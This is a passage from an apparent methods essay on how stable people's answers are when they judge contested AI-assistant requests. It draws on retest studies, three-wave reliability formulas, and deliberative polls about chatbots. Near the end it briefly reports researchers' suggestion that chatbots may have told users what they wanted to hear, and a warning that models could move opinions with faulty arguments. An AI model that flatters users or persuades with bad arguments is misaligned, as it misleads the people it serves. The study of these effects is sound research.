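Boerstler and colleagues built on a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), which used six sacrificial dilemmas. In each, an agent could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants, nearly all of them in the United Kingdom, rated whether the agent should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they rated the same stories again, with the agents renamed to make the stories harder to recognise. Of the 461 people who started, 288 returned and passed the attention checks in both waves.

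On an average story, 49% of people changed their rating after a week, typically by about two points. A move from 6 to 7 doesn't change the verdict, but 14% of people crossed the midpoint and so reversed their judgement. This share ranged from 8% to 20% across stories. Another 6% moved from a verdict to "neither", and 5% moved the other way. Altogether, about a quarter of people did not give the same verdict the second time.

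The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a small group of erratic people. Across the six stories, 46% of participants never reversed a judgement, close to the figure of about 40% that would be expected if everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each story. Most people seem to have had one or two stories on which they could have given either answer.

A third wave a week later, with 241 people, tested whether participants had changed their minds for a reason. Judgements changed for a reason should mostly last, but people who had changed their verdict on a story between the first two waves were much more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about any story after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changed verdicts. That share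 is only a rough guide, because people are often poor at explaining their own judgements. Still, both results suggest that most of the changes were not made for a reason, which fits the kidney studies, where close calls produced most of the switching.

### Choices about health and the environment

Economists have used choice experiments for much longer than AI researchers have, and some have asked the same people the same questions more than once. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, summarise three such studies in health, all of which offered two options per question. Bryan and colleagues (2000) asked students to choose between treatments for knee injuries, and 86% of the answers were the same two weeks later. Agreement was also 86% when the questions were repeated straight after the first questionnaire, so the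 two-week delay seems to have made almost no difference. Ryan and colleagues (2006) asked 47 people aged 60 and over about social care and found 82% agreement after 11 to 60 days. Skjoldborg and colleagues (2009) studied arthritis patients in Denmark, with four months between test and retest, and found 76% agreement in the second interview and 87% in the third.

Environmental studies find less agreement. Liebe and colleagues interviewed people in central Germany about wind farms and asked 172 of them the same five questions eleven months later. Each question offered a choice between a free programme and two that raised electricity bills but limited wind farms, for example by keeping them further from houses. Only 59% of the answers were the same both times. One person in five repeated all five answers, and 6% repeated none.

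Part of the difference between the two fields comes from the number of options. With three options, people have more ways to change their answer and are less likely to repeat it by chance. Liebe and colleagues report a kappa of 0.38, compared with about 0.65 in the first two health studies, so a gap remains after allowing for chance. They say that people rarely changed their decision about whether to pay, but in their figures only 75% of answers matched when the two paid programmes are counted as one choice.

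The longest of these studies is by Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*. They asked 1,000 people in Switzerland to choose one of two policies for removing traces of drugs and chemicals from waste water, or no change. They sent everyone the same six questions again after six months and after two years, and 131 people answered all three times. Those people gave the same answer 63% of the time after six months and 59% of the time after two years.

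| Subject | Options | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, contested pairs | 2 | Up to two weeks | About 80% (estimated) |
| Knee treatments | 2 | Two weeks | 86% |
| Social care | 2 | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Arthritis treatments | 2 | Four months | 76%, then 87% |
| Water policy | 3 | A few minutes | 80% |
| Water policy | 3 | Six months | 63% |
| Wind farms | 3 | Eleven months | 59% |
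| Water policy | 3 | Two years | 59% |

In the same survey, 250 of the Swiss respondents saw their first question again a few minutes later, and one in five chose differently. After two years, 41% of answers had changed, so about half of that inconsistency was already present within the first survey. Agreement fell by only four points between six months and two years. Most of the change appeared early, which is hard to explain if people were steadily revising their views.

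Unlike the kidney researchers, Brouwer and colleagues asked people how certain they were of each choice. People who felt more certain were more likely to repeat their answer after both 6 and 24 months. A larger difference between the options also predicted consistency at 6 months, but not at 24. These results agree with the kidney results on close calls, and suggest that asking people how certain they are can identify many of the answers likely to change.

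### When the average holds still

In the German study, as in the earlier example about Dana, most of the switching did not show in the totals. The free programme received 37% of answers the first time and 35% the second, although 41% of all answers had changed. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* similarly reports that only 57.9% of choices matched when a question was repeated, but the overall shares did not differ significantly.

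Economists usually also estimate willingness to pay, the amount of money that would just offset a change in some feature. They calculate it by dividing the weight people give the feature by the weight they give price. In the German study, one of eight such estimates changed significantly. The amount people were willing to pay to keep turbines 1,500 metres from houses instead of 750 fell from €1.90 a month to €0.93 eleven months later.

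The Swiss estimates varied more. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, average willingness to pay for cleaner water fell from 103 to 77 francs a year after six months and then rose to 87. Brouwer and colleagues conclude that these values are not stable. But among all 304 people who answered the first two surveys, including those 131, the estimate rose from 106 to 141 francs over the same six months. Because the estimate fell by a quarter in the smaller group and rose by a third in the larger one, these results are weak evidence of how the public's views were changing. The smaller group's 95% intervals also overlap considerably, at 72 to 133 francs in the first survey and 50 to 104 in the second.

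Researchers disagree about how much answers usually change when people are asked again. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, a study of beach erosion, states that retests generally find significant differences in both preferences and willingness to pay. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments*, in which people answered questions about food technologies twice, six months apart, reports that preferences were highly stable and choices highly consistent. The subject and the method of analysis probably both matter, but there are too few studies to separate their effects.

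In a survey about Dana, the share of people who want the assistant to help is probably more dependable than a claim about relative weights. With the invented weights used earlier, a false statement about the heating counts two and a half times as much as the prospect of a shelter. That ratio combines the errors in two estimates, so it could change noticeably in a second survey even if support for helping stayed the same.

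### From kidneys to contested requests

The finding most likely to carry over is that people change their answers more often when the choice is close, because it appears in different forms in the kidney and water studies. People should almost always repeat their answer when Dana asks for a forged bank statement, and change it more often when she asks for a truthful reply that delays the eviction. If the survey offers two replies and repeats the question within a few weeks, agreement of around 80% between the two rounds would be in line with the studies above, and 76% would not be unusual. With all four replies, agreement could be nearer 60%, and much of the switching might be between neighbouring replies such as "help" and "help with a warning".

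These are rough expectations, because the kidney studies concerned allocation, and respondents had to give the kidney to one of the patients. When an assistant can refuse, one of the options is to do nothing, as in the sacrificial dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues warn against assuming that results from such dilemmas apply to choices between two actions, and the same caution applies to using the kidney results to predict choices about refusal. Both kinds of study found a moderate amount of switching over one or two weeks, which is somewhat reassuring. But the kidney studies presented patients as short lists of features, whereas Dana's case is a story. People may remember a story better, which would raise agreement between their answers, or read it differently each time, which would lower it.

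None of these studies used a veil of ignorance either. Participants in the kidney studies judged as outsiders with nothing to gain, so they had no position for a veil to hide. A respondent behind a veil has to imagine several positions and combine them, which gives her more chances to reach a different answer. In the earlier example with four people affected, full help and help with a warning had almost the same average score, so someone who goes by the average may well switch between them. Someone who wants to protect whoever does worst has little reason to switch, because help with a warning is clearly better by that standard. Stability behind a veil could therefore depend on which principle a person follows, but apparently nobody has tested this.

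All the published figures may also be too high, because so many people left the studies between surveys. The second kidney study lost more than a third of its recruits, and the larger one by Keswani and colleagues lost an even greater share. In the Swiss study, 52% of those who took the final survey belonged to an environmental organisation, compared with about 41% of those who never came back. Members repeated their answers more often in two of the three comparisons between surveys. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* also found a significant selection problem. If the people who leave a study of contested requests care less about the subject, the public as a whole will be less consistent than the people who stay.

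## Telling random error from a change of mind

In the earlier table, 24 of 100 people changed their answer about Dana's eviction between two surveys. This could happen if nobody changed their mind but everyone gave the wrong answer about 14% of the time, or if nobody made a mistake and 24 people changed their minds. Two surveys aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they provide only one measure of agreement, and the researcher needs to estimate both the error rate and the share of people who changed their minds.

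A third survey helps tell mistakes from changes of mind, because only changes of mind build up over time. If all the switching comes from mistakes, people's first and third answers will match as often as their first and second, 76% of the time. If it all comes from people changing their minds at a steady rate, the first and third answers will match only about 64% of the time, because people have had twice as long to change.

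### Heise's three-wave method

The sociologist David Heise published formulas based on this idea in 1969. The formulas work better for numerical scores than for yes-or-no answers, so suppose respondents rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be for the assistant to help Dana. The researcher calculates the correlation between ratings in each pair of waves (r12, r23 and r13). Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between people's views, and the rest is error. Stability is the correlation between people's real views at two times.

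Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, shows that the correlation between two waves equals the reliability multiplied by the stability:

r12 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to wave 2

r23 = reliability × stability from wave 2 to wave 3

r13 = reliability × stability from wave 1 to wave 2 × stability from wave 2 to wave 3

With only two waves, the researcher has r12 and nothing to split it with. With three, multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 cancels the stabilities, which gives

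reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

stability from wave 1 to wave 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23)

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between waves 1 and 2 and between waves 2 and 3, and 0.55 between waves 1 and 3 (r13). The reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.55, or 0.65. The stability is 0.55² / (0.60 × 0.60), or 0.84. People's real views therefore moved only a little, and error caused most of the inconsistency. This result depends heavily on r13. The next table gives the results for different values of r13, with the other two correlations held at 0.60.

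| Correlation between waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability from wave 1 to wave 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (all error) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.36 (all change) | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Valera applied the method to 74 people who took a knowledge test before a training course, immediately after it and six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated at only 0.59, but the test's estimated reliability was 0.98. If that estimate is right, the correlation was low almost entirely because some people learned more than others. That is plausible for a course, although 0.98 is suspiciously high for such a short test.

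### When the formulas fail

The formulas assume that reliability is the same in every wave. If respondents read less carefully by the third survey, r13 falls and the researcher mistakes carelessness for a change of mind. Valera also describes a variant by Wiley and Wiley that lets reliability differ between waves, but it assumes the amount of error stays the same, so it wouldn't solve this problem.

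The method also assumes that a person's view in wave 1 affects her view in wave 3 only through her view in wave 2. Suppose a respondent is furious with her landlord during the second survey and has calmed down by the third. She meant every answer, but the formulas count her temporary change as error. Memory can cause the opposite mistake. If people remember and repeat their last answer but have forgotten the one before, neighbouring waves look too similar and the estimated reliability is too high. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* tests the method and finds that even minor violations of the assumption about change can bias the results considerably.

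The method also needs many people. With 200 respondents, sampling error alone would give the stability of 0.84 a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.1. This range is consistent with anything from substantial change to none, and it extends above 1, the highest value a correlation can take. Valera got values above 1 from a survey of 30 school pupils. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 1,200 people.

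With yes-or-no answers, someone who really favours helping can only err towards refusing, so reliability depends on how opinion is split. If everyone clicks the wrong reply 10% of the time, reliability is 0.64 when opinion is evenly divided, but only 0.39 when 90% of people are on one side. If support changes between waves, so does reliability, and the formulas no longer hold.

A simpler check works for yes-or-no questions asked three times. The researcher takes everyone who gave one answer that differed from the other two and notes whether it came first, second or third. If people switch at random, each position is equally likely, even if some people switch much more than others. A lasting change of mind puts the odd answer first or last, as in "help, refuse, refuse". If 60 people gave one odd answer, random switching would put it second for about 20 of them. If it came second for only eight,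 some of them had probably changed their minds. Growing carelessness could also put odd answers last, so the researcher should check that they often come first as well.

### Converse, Achen and the missing opinions

Political scientists have argued for decades about what this kind of switching means. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse reported on a study that asked American voters the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. Answers four years apart were as closely related as answers two years apart. By Heise's later formulas, that pattern means a stability of 1, which implies that real views had not changed at all and the switching was random.

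Converse concluded that many of the people who switched answers had no real view. He proposed that some people hold a perfectly stable opinion on an issue, while the others answer at random. This model fitted the answers to one question almost perfectly. The question was whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electricity, and he estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a settled opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he put this down to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

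Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much of the inconsistency in people's answers came from vague questions and answer categories, and concluded that they explained nearly all of it. On his account, people have real opinions that surveys measure badly.

Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who brought up an issue unprompted in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it. The questions therefore worked well enough for people who cared about the subject. But those people may also have found vague questions easier to interpret, so his test doesn't rule out Achen's explanation.

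Three survey waves can't always distinguish guessing from misreported firm views either. Answers would agree between any two waves 65% of the time if 30% of people had firm views and the rest guessed, or if everyone had a firm view and misreported it 23% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, any given sequence of three answers is as common in the first case as in the second. Over ten answers, about 30% of people would never vary in the first case, compared with 8% in the second.

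The smaller kidney studies repeated some pairs up to twenty times. On contested pairs, more people gave the same answer every time than would be expected if everyone had the same error rate, but the rest were much more consistent than if they had been guessing. Most people seem to have had at least some preference.

Both sides of the dispute agree that most switching is random, and Zaller and Feldman (1992) say that three- and five-wave panels strongly suggest this. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, attribute much of the switching to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people's decisions are partly random even when they know what they want. They argue that neither a lack of opinions nor bad questions explain most of it. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer when a question was repeated. Improving the wording made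 no significant difference in the four questions where they tested it.

To test this, Jenke and King told people only that one candidate had, for example, a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. Anyone who wanted the best chance of a good result should have chosen that candidate every time, but in eight such experiments about half the participants did not. Some of them may have been hedging by deliberately splitting their votes between the two candidates, though, and might split them the same way next week. The wording of a question also seems to matter more than the four tests suggest. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation, although its seven-point scale gave them more answers to switch between.

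In Dana's case, what the researcher should do depends on which of the three explanations is right. If respondents have no view, the researcher should let them say so. If the story is vague, the researcher should rewrite it. If respondents have a view but their answers vary randomly around it, repeating the question and averaging the answers will give a better estimate of that view.

### Four groups of kidney respondents

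All this assumes that few people really change their minds. Keswani and colleagues, whose kidney study appeared in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, looked for people who do. On average, the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

The paper defines response stability in two conflicting ways. The text describes it as the share of answers that deviate from a person's usual choice, but the formula calculates the share that match that choice. The formula is the one to use because the paper gives the range as 0.5 to 1, and with two options, at most half the answers can deviate. Changing 6–20% of answers therefore means a stability of 80–94%.

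Keswani and colleagues divided people into four groups by splitting them at the median on response stability and on model stability. They also measured entropy, which is how evenly each person's fitted model spread its weight over the eight features of a patient. Entropy is zero if one feature has all the weight and highest if all eight have equal weight.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
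|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with fairly simple models and relied more on their top feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more complex models, then simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and shifted weight between them |

The simplification was modest. Entropy correlated with session number at −0.23 among people whose answers and models were both stable, and at −0.19 among those whose answers were stable but whose models were not.

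The evidence of shifting weights among the least stable people is harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and a running total of the shifts in weights, which can only grow. People were also placed in this group partly because their models differed between sessions. Careless answers would produce much the same pattern, because they make the fitted models weight features the person never considered, and different ones each time.

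The grouping may be flawed. The printed formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the scores for successive sessions instead of averaging them. If the researchers used this formula, people who attended more sessions would have looked more stable.

The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. Models trained separately on each person's answers made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a single model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was only 5 per 100, but that model made more errors for every group than the separate models did.

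Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But for the least stable people, models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. (For the second session, the trend just missed statistical significance.) A constant rate of mistakes in people's answers wouldn't cause this trend, but changing priorities or growing carelessness would.

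### Tired or learning

Suppose a respondent considers eight features in her first session and little besides life expectancy in her last. She may be tired of the task and looking for a shortcut, or she may have worked out, after a few hundred choices, that she cares most about life expectancy. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore the change if she is tired and follow it if she has learned something. They also point out that choices alone can't show which is true, since both explanations predict the same choices. Entropy can also fall because she makes fewer mistakes as she gets used to the task, even if her priorities haven't changed.

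The timing of the changes could provide some evidence of whether people were tired or learning. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart. Tiredness should build up during a session and mostly wear off before the next one, while learning should carry over. A researcher could therefore compare the first and last twenty choices in each session. But people can also get bored with a whole study, and that would carry over too. A researcher could check for this by inviting them back a month later for a session of only ten cases. If they start paying attention to the neglected features again, they were probably tired.

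Researchers can ask people directly about their choices, but people's explanations have limits. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature influenced their decisions. Those with stable answers rated more features as important than the models fitted to their answers suggested they used. They may have misjudged how they decided, or described how they thought they ought to decide. The models may also have missed features that mattered only occasionally.

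### What to do with conflicting answers

For a survey about Dana, the researcher could combine these checks as follows:

1. She asks the question in three sessions and repeats it a few minutes later in the first one, as a baseline for random switching. She also asks at the start of each session how preoccupied people are, because in Jenke and King's surveys, very preoccupied people switched 13 percentage points more often than people who were not preoccupied at all.
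2. After the final answer, she asks people to explain it in their own words. If she asked earlier, giving reasons could itself change the later answers.
3. She then shows people who switched their conflicting answers, in random order and without dates, so that they don't simply defend the latest one. They say which answer they stand by, or that they find the choice close, had pictured different facts or have no view.
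4. A week later, she asks the original question again. People who said they stood by "refuse" should now choose it.
5. Finally, she counts how many lasting changes went in each direction.

Suppose 40 people switched from "help" to "help with a warning" and stayed there, while only ten switched the other way. Random switching would rarely produce such a lopsided result, so something probably pushed many of them in the same direction. If those who switched say they had overlooked Dana's growing debt, and those who didn't switch rarely mention it, the people who switched probably learned something about the case. If they can't say why they switched, and also answered more and more quickly, they may have settled on a comfortable middle option. An argument they heard between sessions could also have changed their answers, but testing that requires a separate experiment.

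Respondents who see their two answers side by side may feel accused of inconsistency and invent a reason for the difference. The instructions should therefore explain that many people answer differently the second time, and "the choice is close" should be as easy to select as any other reply. Even then, a confident explanation is only moderate evidence that a respondent changed her mind. The evidence is stronger if she gives the same answer a week later.

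### Which answer to follow

Suppose a respondent says "help" in the first session and "refuse" in the last. A company that wants an assistant to respect her view has to choose whether to follow her earlier answer, follow her later one, average the two, or take no rule from her. Keswani and colleagues raise this question and say the answer depends on why she changed. They note that existing technical methods can give recent choices more weight and reduce the influence of random ones, but don't distinguish between kinds of change.

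The case for trusting a respondent's earlier answer over her later one is strongest when something has made her judgement worse in between. She may have been fresh in the first session and exhausted in the last. Or she may have chosen a rule without knowing her role in the scenario, then dropped it on learning that she was the landlord, in which case the earlier answer was the impartial one. But an answer doesn't deserve more weight just because it came first, since people sometimes answer before they have understood a case.

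A respondent's later answer deserves more weight than her earlier one if she can point to something she had missed and still holds the new view a week later. Using the earlier answer would hold her to an opinion she now thinks is mistaken, and would be unfair to people who take time to think. If she can't give a reason for the change, though, the two answers may differ only by chance.

Averaging makes sense when the differences are random. If she misreports a steady view 14% of the time, taking the majority of three answers reduces the chance of getting her view wrong to about 5%. A company that needs one rule for everyone can similarly average over thousands of people, though this doesn't remove the bias towards 50% that random mistakes cause. Averaging works badly when she has changed her mind, because it mixes in a view she has abandoned. It can also produce a compromise she never held.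 "Help with a warning" lies between "help" and "refuse", but she may think it the worst of the three, since it lectures Dana and still delays the landlords.

The company can reasonably take no rule from her answers if she has no view, or if she finds the replies equally good and would accept either. But the assistant still has to respond when Dana asks, so it will follow a default that somebody else chose. Ignoring everyone who wavers also gives more influence to people who never doubt themselves. The company could instead record her as undecided and publish the share of undecided people along with the other shares.

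Most studies will never find out why a particular person changed their answer. When the reason is unknown, it seems best to average repeated answers when estimating what the public wants, and to let a later answer replace an earlier one only if the person confirms it after seeing both. An assistant that adapts to a single user can simply tell her that her answers conflict and ask which one she wants it to follow.

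## Testing whether an answer survives information and argument

A respondent who says "help" on three different days may never have thought about how a delay would hurt the retired couple, and might switch to "refuse" if somebody mentioned it. To find out whether her answer is a considered view, the researcher has to give her the relevant facts, the best opposing reasons and time to think, then ask again. The test of reflective endorsement in the harvesting game did this with a single fact, the player's own position.

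### Three answers and a control group

In the first session, everyone reads Dana's story, chooses a reply and says how close the choice was. They also rate considerations, such as how much it matters that anyone taken to court may reply. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) includes a questionnaire of this type, in which AI agents rate considerations and rank their preferences before and after a discussion. Collecting both ratings and choices lets the researcher see whether someone who changes her choice has also changed her view of a reason. The questionnaire given after the discussion reminds the agents of their earlier answers. A survey of people should leave out this reminder, because some would stick to an answer just to look consistent.

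A computer then randomly assigns each respondent to deliberate or to join a control group that answers again without deliberating. Those who deliberate first get facts that the story leaves out, such as how long a truthful answer usually delays an eviction. Next they read the strongest reasons for each of the four replies, in random order and at equal length, each approved by somebody who holds that view. Showing people only the reasons against their own answer would be a harsher test, but it would be worse because it can change the minds of people who would have kept their answer after hearing both sides. Finally, they discuss the case in small groups with people who disagree.

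Both groups give their second answer on the same day, in private, and their third about two months later, with no new material in between. Invented results for 200 people in each group might look like this:

| | Control group | Deliberating group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the assistant to draft the document: first answer | 60% | 60% |
| Second answer | 60% | 45% |
| Third answer | 60% | 47% |
| Gave the same answer the first and second time | 76% | 65% |
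| Gave the same answer the second and third time | 76% | 84% |

Among people who deliberated, 35% changed their answer between the first and second times they were asked. In the control group, 24% did, through random error or because of something that happened in between. Without the control group, the researcher might attribute all of the changes among people who deliberated to the arguments.

The 15-point gap in support at the second answer is the combined effect of the facts, the reasons and the discussion. Adding a third group that reads the material but doesn't discuss it would show how much the discussion contributes. By the third answer, support had recovered by only two points, so most of the effect lasted. A recovery to 58% would have meant that the deliberation changed little beyond what people said that day.

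The last row compares how firm the answers were. Among people who had deliberated, 84% repeated their second answer, compared with 76% of those who had not. With 200 people in each group, eight points is about the smallest gap that could be distinguished from chance.

### How a deliberative poll works

Political scientists already use much of this design. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organisers have since held over 150 of these polls in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

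The organisers first survey a sample of the public on a list of proposals, usually on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favour). They then send participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups. Each group has to agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, but doesn't have to agree on the proposals. The experts answer the questions in a session that everyone attends. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate until participants have covered the agenda, and participants then answer the original survey again.

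### What changed in the chatbot forum

In October 2023, the lab and Meta used this method to ask how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who deliberated online over a weekend, and a control group of 1,108 who only completed the two surveys. None of the proposals described a request as specific as Dana's, but several were about when a chatbot should hold back. The table gives the percentage of participants in favour before and after the weekend.

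| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant may discuss things in ways, or on topics, that some people find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Any chatbot may do so if users are informed | 56 → 50 | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
| A chatbot built for a task should not answer questions outside it | 50 → 52 | 53 → 59 | 52 → 62 | 61 → 68 |
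| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that | 42 → 48 | 41 → 49 | 41 → 56 | 43 → 58 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

Only five of the 24 changes in average rating differed significantly from the control group's. These were the Brazilian change on offensive topics for any chatbot, both Spanish changes on questions outside a chatbot's purpose, and both German changes on romance. The German results are less convincing because the two German groups already differed on both proposals before deliberation and then moved towards each other, as they would if part of the original gap had been due to chance.

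The American results show why the control group matters. Support for keeping entertaining chatbots to their role rose by almost 16 points, and Chang and colleagues say that deliberating made participants more willing to limit such chatbots. But the average rating rose by 0.58 among participants and by 0.30 in the control group, and the difference was not significant. The share of participants who answered "do not know" also fell from 24% to 13%, which accounts for much of the rise in support. On whether an assistant may be offensive, the control group moved by more than half a point without deliberating, while the participants hardly moved.

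Deliberation had a clearer effect on a question about privacy. Participants in all four countries became more opposed to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them, and in three countries the change was significantly larger than the control group's. In the United States, the share opposed rose from 36% to 52%. Chang and colleagues compared changes on 36 proposals across the four countries, and 30 of the 144 changes differed significantly from the control group's. Chance alone would produce about seven.

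Chang and colleagues also describe opinions that did not shift as considered judgements, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. But an unchanged average can't establish that participants kept their opinions, because switches in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the earlier table about Dana. To support the claim, researchers would need to report how many individuals kept their answer and compare that with the control group.

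About 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The organisers sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended, so nobody can compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group. People who choose to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may respond to arguments differently from people who don't.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a follow-up forum in which 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa deliberated about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another forum, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of using agents for high-stakes medical or financial tasks, but more open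 to it if the user had to approve the final step. This suggests that a survey about a contested request should let people choose help with conditions like this one, as well as help or refusal.

### A panel on fifteen difficult requests

Dana's request comes from *AI Delphi Experiment*, whose design is better suited to studying contested requests. In a Delphi study, panellists answer separately, see one another's answers and then answer again. This study covers fifteen requests about education, finance, healthcare, law, religion and everyday life. One user wants a treatment plan that goes against current medical advice, and another wants promotional material for a disproven "cure".

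In the first round, panellists say what the AI should do, what principle they are applying, and what they expect others to object to most. In the second, they see answers from the other panellists and from ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decide whether to revise their own. The study does not appear to have any published results yet.

Asking people to predict the main objection is a good idea, because someone who can't name one has probably not considered the other side. But the design has no control group and no delayed third round. Panellists also see the human and AI answers in the same round, so the organiser can't tell which of them led someone to revise an answer. The organiser could fix this by showing the AI answers to only a random half of the panel.

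### Discussing the question with an AI

Gathering thousands of people into moderated groups is hard, but each of them could easily talk to a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such conversations change people's views as deliberative polls do. It used 65 policy proposals from four American polls. About half came from the chatbot forum, and the rest concerned voting, energy, taxes and benefits.

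The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them discussed the topic with the model, while a control group chatted about travel. Conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed, and ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of this movement is the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice, but views moved significantly more than in the control group.

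Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such association in the control group and conclude that discussing the topic explains it. That is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large, so a real association there was more likely to be missed. Testing directly whether the two associations differ would provide stronger evidence.

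The benchmark also has the weaknesses of the polls it is based on. In the American part of the chatbot forum, only four of 36 changes differed significantly from the control group's, so many of the changes in the benchmark may be little more than noise. Hewitt and colleagues note that such noise makes the association look weaker than it is.

Conversations with AI did not bring people's views closer together. In the original polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, which was not significantly more than in the control group, and the party gap did not shrink. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

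If they are right, an AI partner is a poor way to expose people to opposing reasons. A respondent who wants to help Dana might hear ten minutes of polite agreement, keep the same answer and appear to have passed the test. Kroner Dale and colleagues also warn that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or incomplete arguments. Randomly assigning people to different models would reveal a bias only if the models didn't all share it, and all six had similar effects on people's views.

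Researchers can use AI more safely by having respondents read reasons written by people, then letting them ask a model factual questions, and checking a sample of the conversations for errors and flattery. They can also tell some models to argue for helping Dana and others to argue for refusing. If respondents' final answers depend heavily on which model they were given, those answers are not very well considered.

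### Group pressure, slanted briefings and drift

In a group discussion, a shy respondent may change her answer because everyone else disagrees with her, even if their reasons don't persuade her. The narrower spread of opinion after deliberative polls is consistent with this, although good arguments would also narrow it. Stanford's online platform controls the queue to speak, nudges quiet participants and intervenes when people are uncivil. These measures make it harder for a few talkative people to dominate, but participants can still tell which side has the majority.

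Assigning people to groups at random lets researchers test for social pressure. If the facts persuade people, groups that start with different majorities should move in broadly the same direction, whereas people who conform should move towards their own group's initial majority view. The test isn't perfect, because a larger majority also thinks of more arguments for its side. It helps to compare people who discussed the case with people who only read about it, and to look at the third answer, which respondents give once they are away from the group.

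Discussion also makes the statistics less certain, because members of one group hear the same arguments and may shift together. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the variance of an average is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent people. Two hundred participants would then provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The tests Chang and colleagues describe appear to treat participants as independent, so some of the results they report as significant may not be significant once grouping is taken into account.

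The organisers have influence too, since they choose the facts, the experts and the proposals. Meta helped run the 2023 forum and picked the four countries, and in all four the share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points. But an advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, and some of the shifts were less favourable to the company. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, and more opposed to the undisclosed use of past conversations.

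Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no selection of information is completely neutral. Opinions can also shift in different directions in different forums. The claim that people will feel less lonely with AI gained support in 2023 but lost it in 2024, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab. The briefing, the countries and the technology had all changed, so the reason is unclear. For Dana's case, it would be better to have a tenants' group and a landlords' group each write a briefing, and to give each version to a random half of the participants. If support for helping differs by 20 points between the halves, the result depends heavily on which briefing people read.

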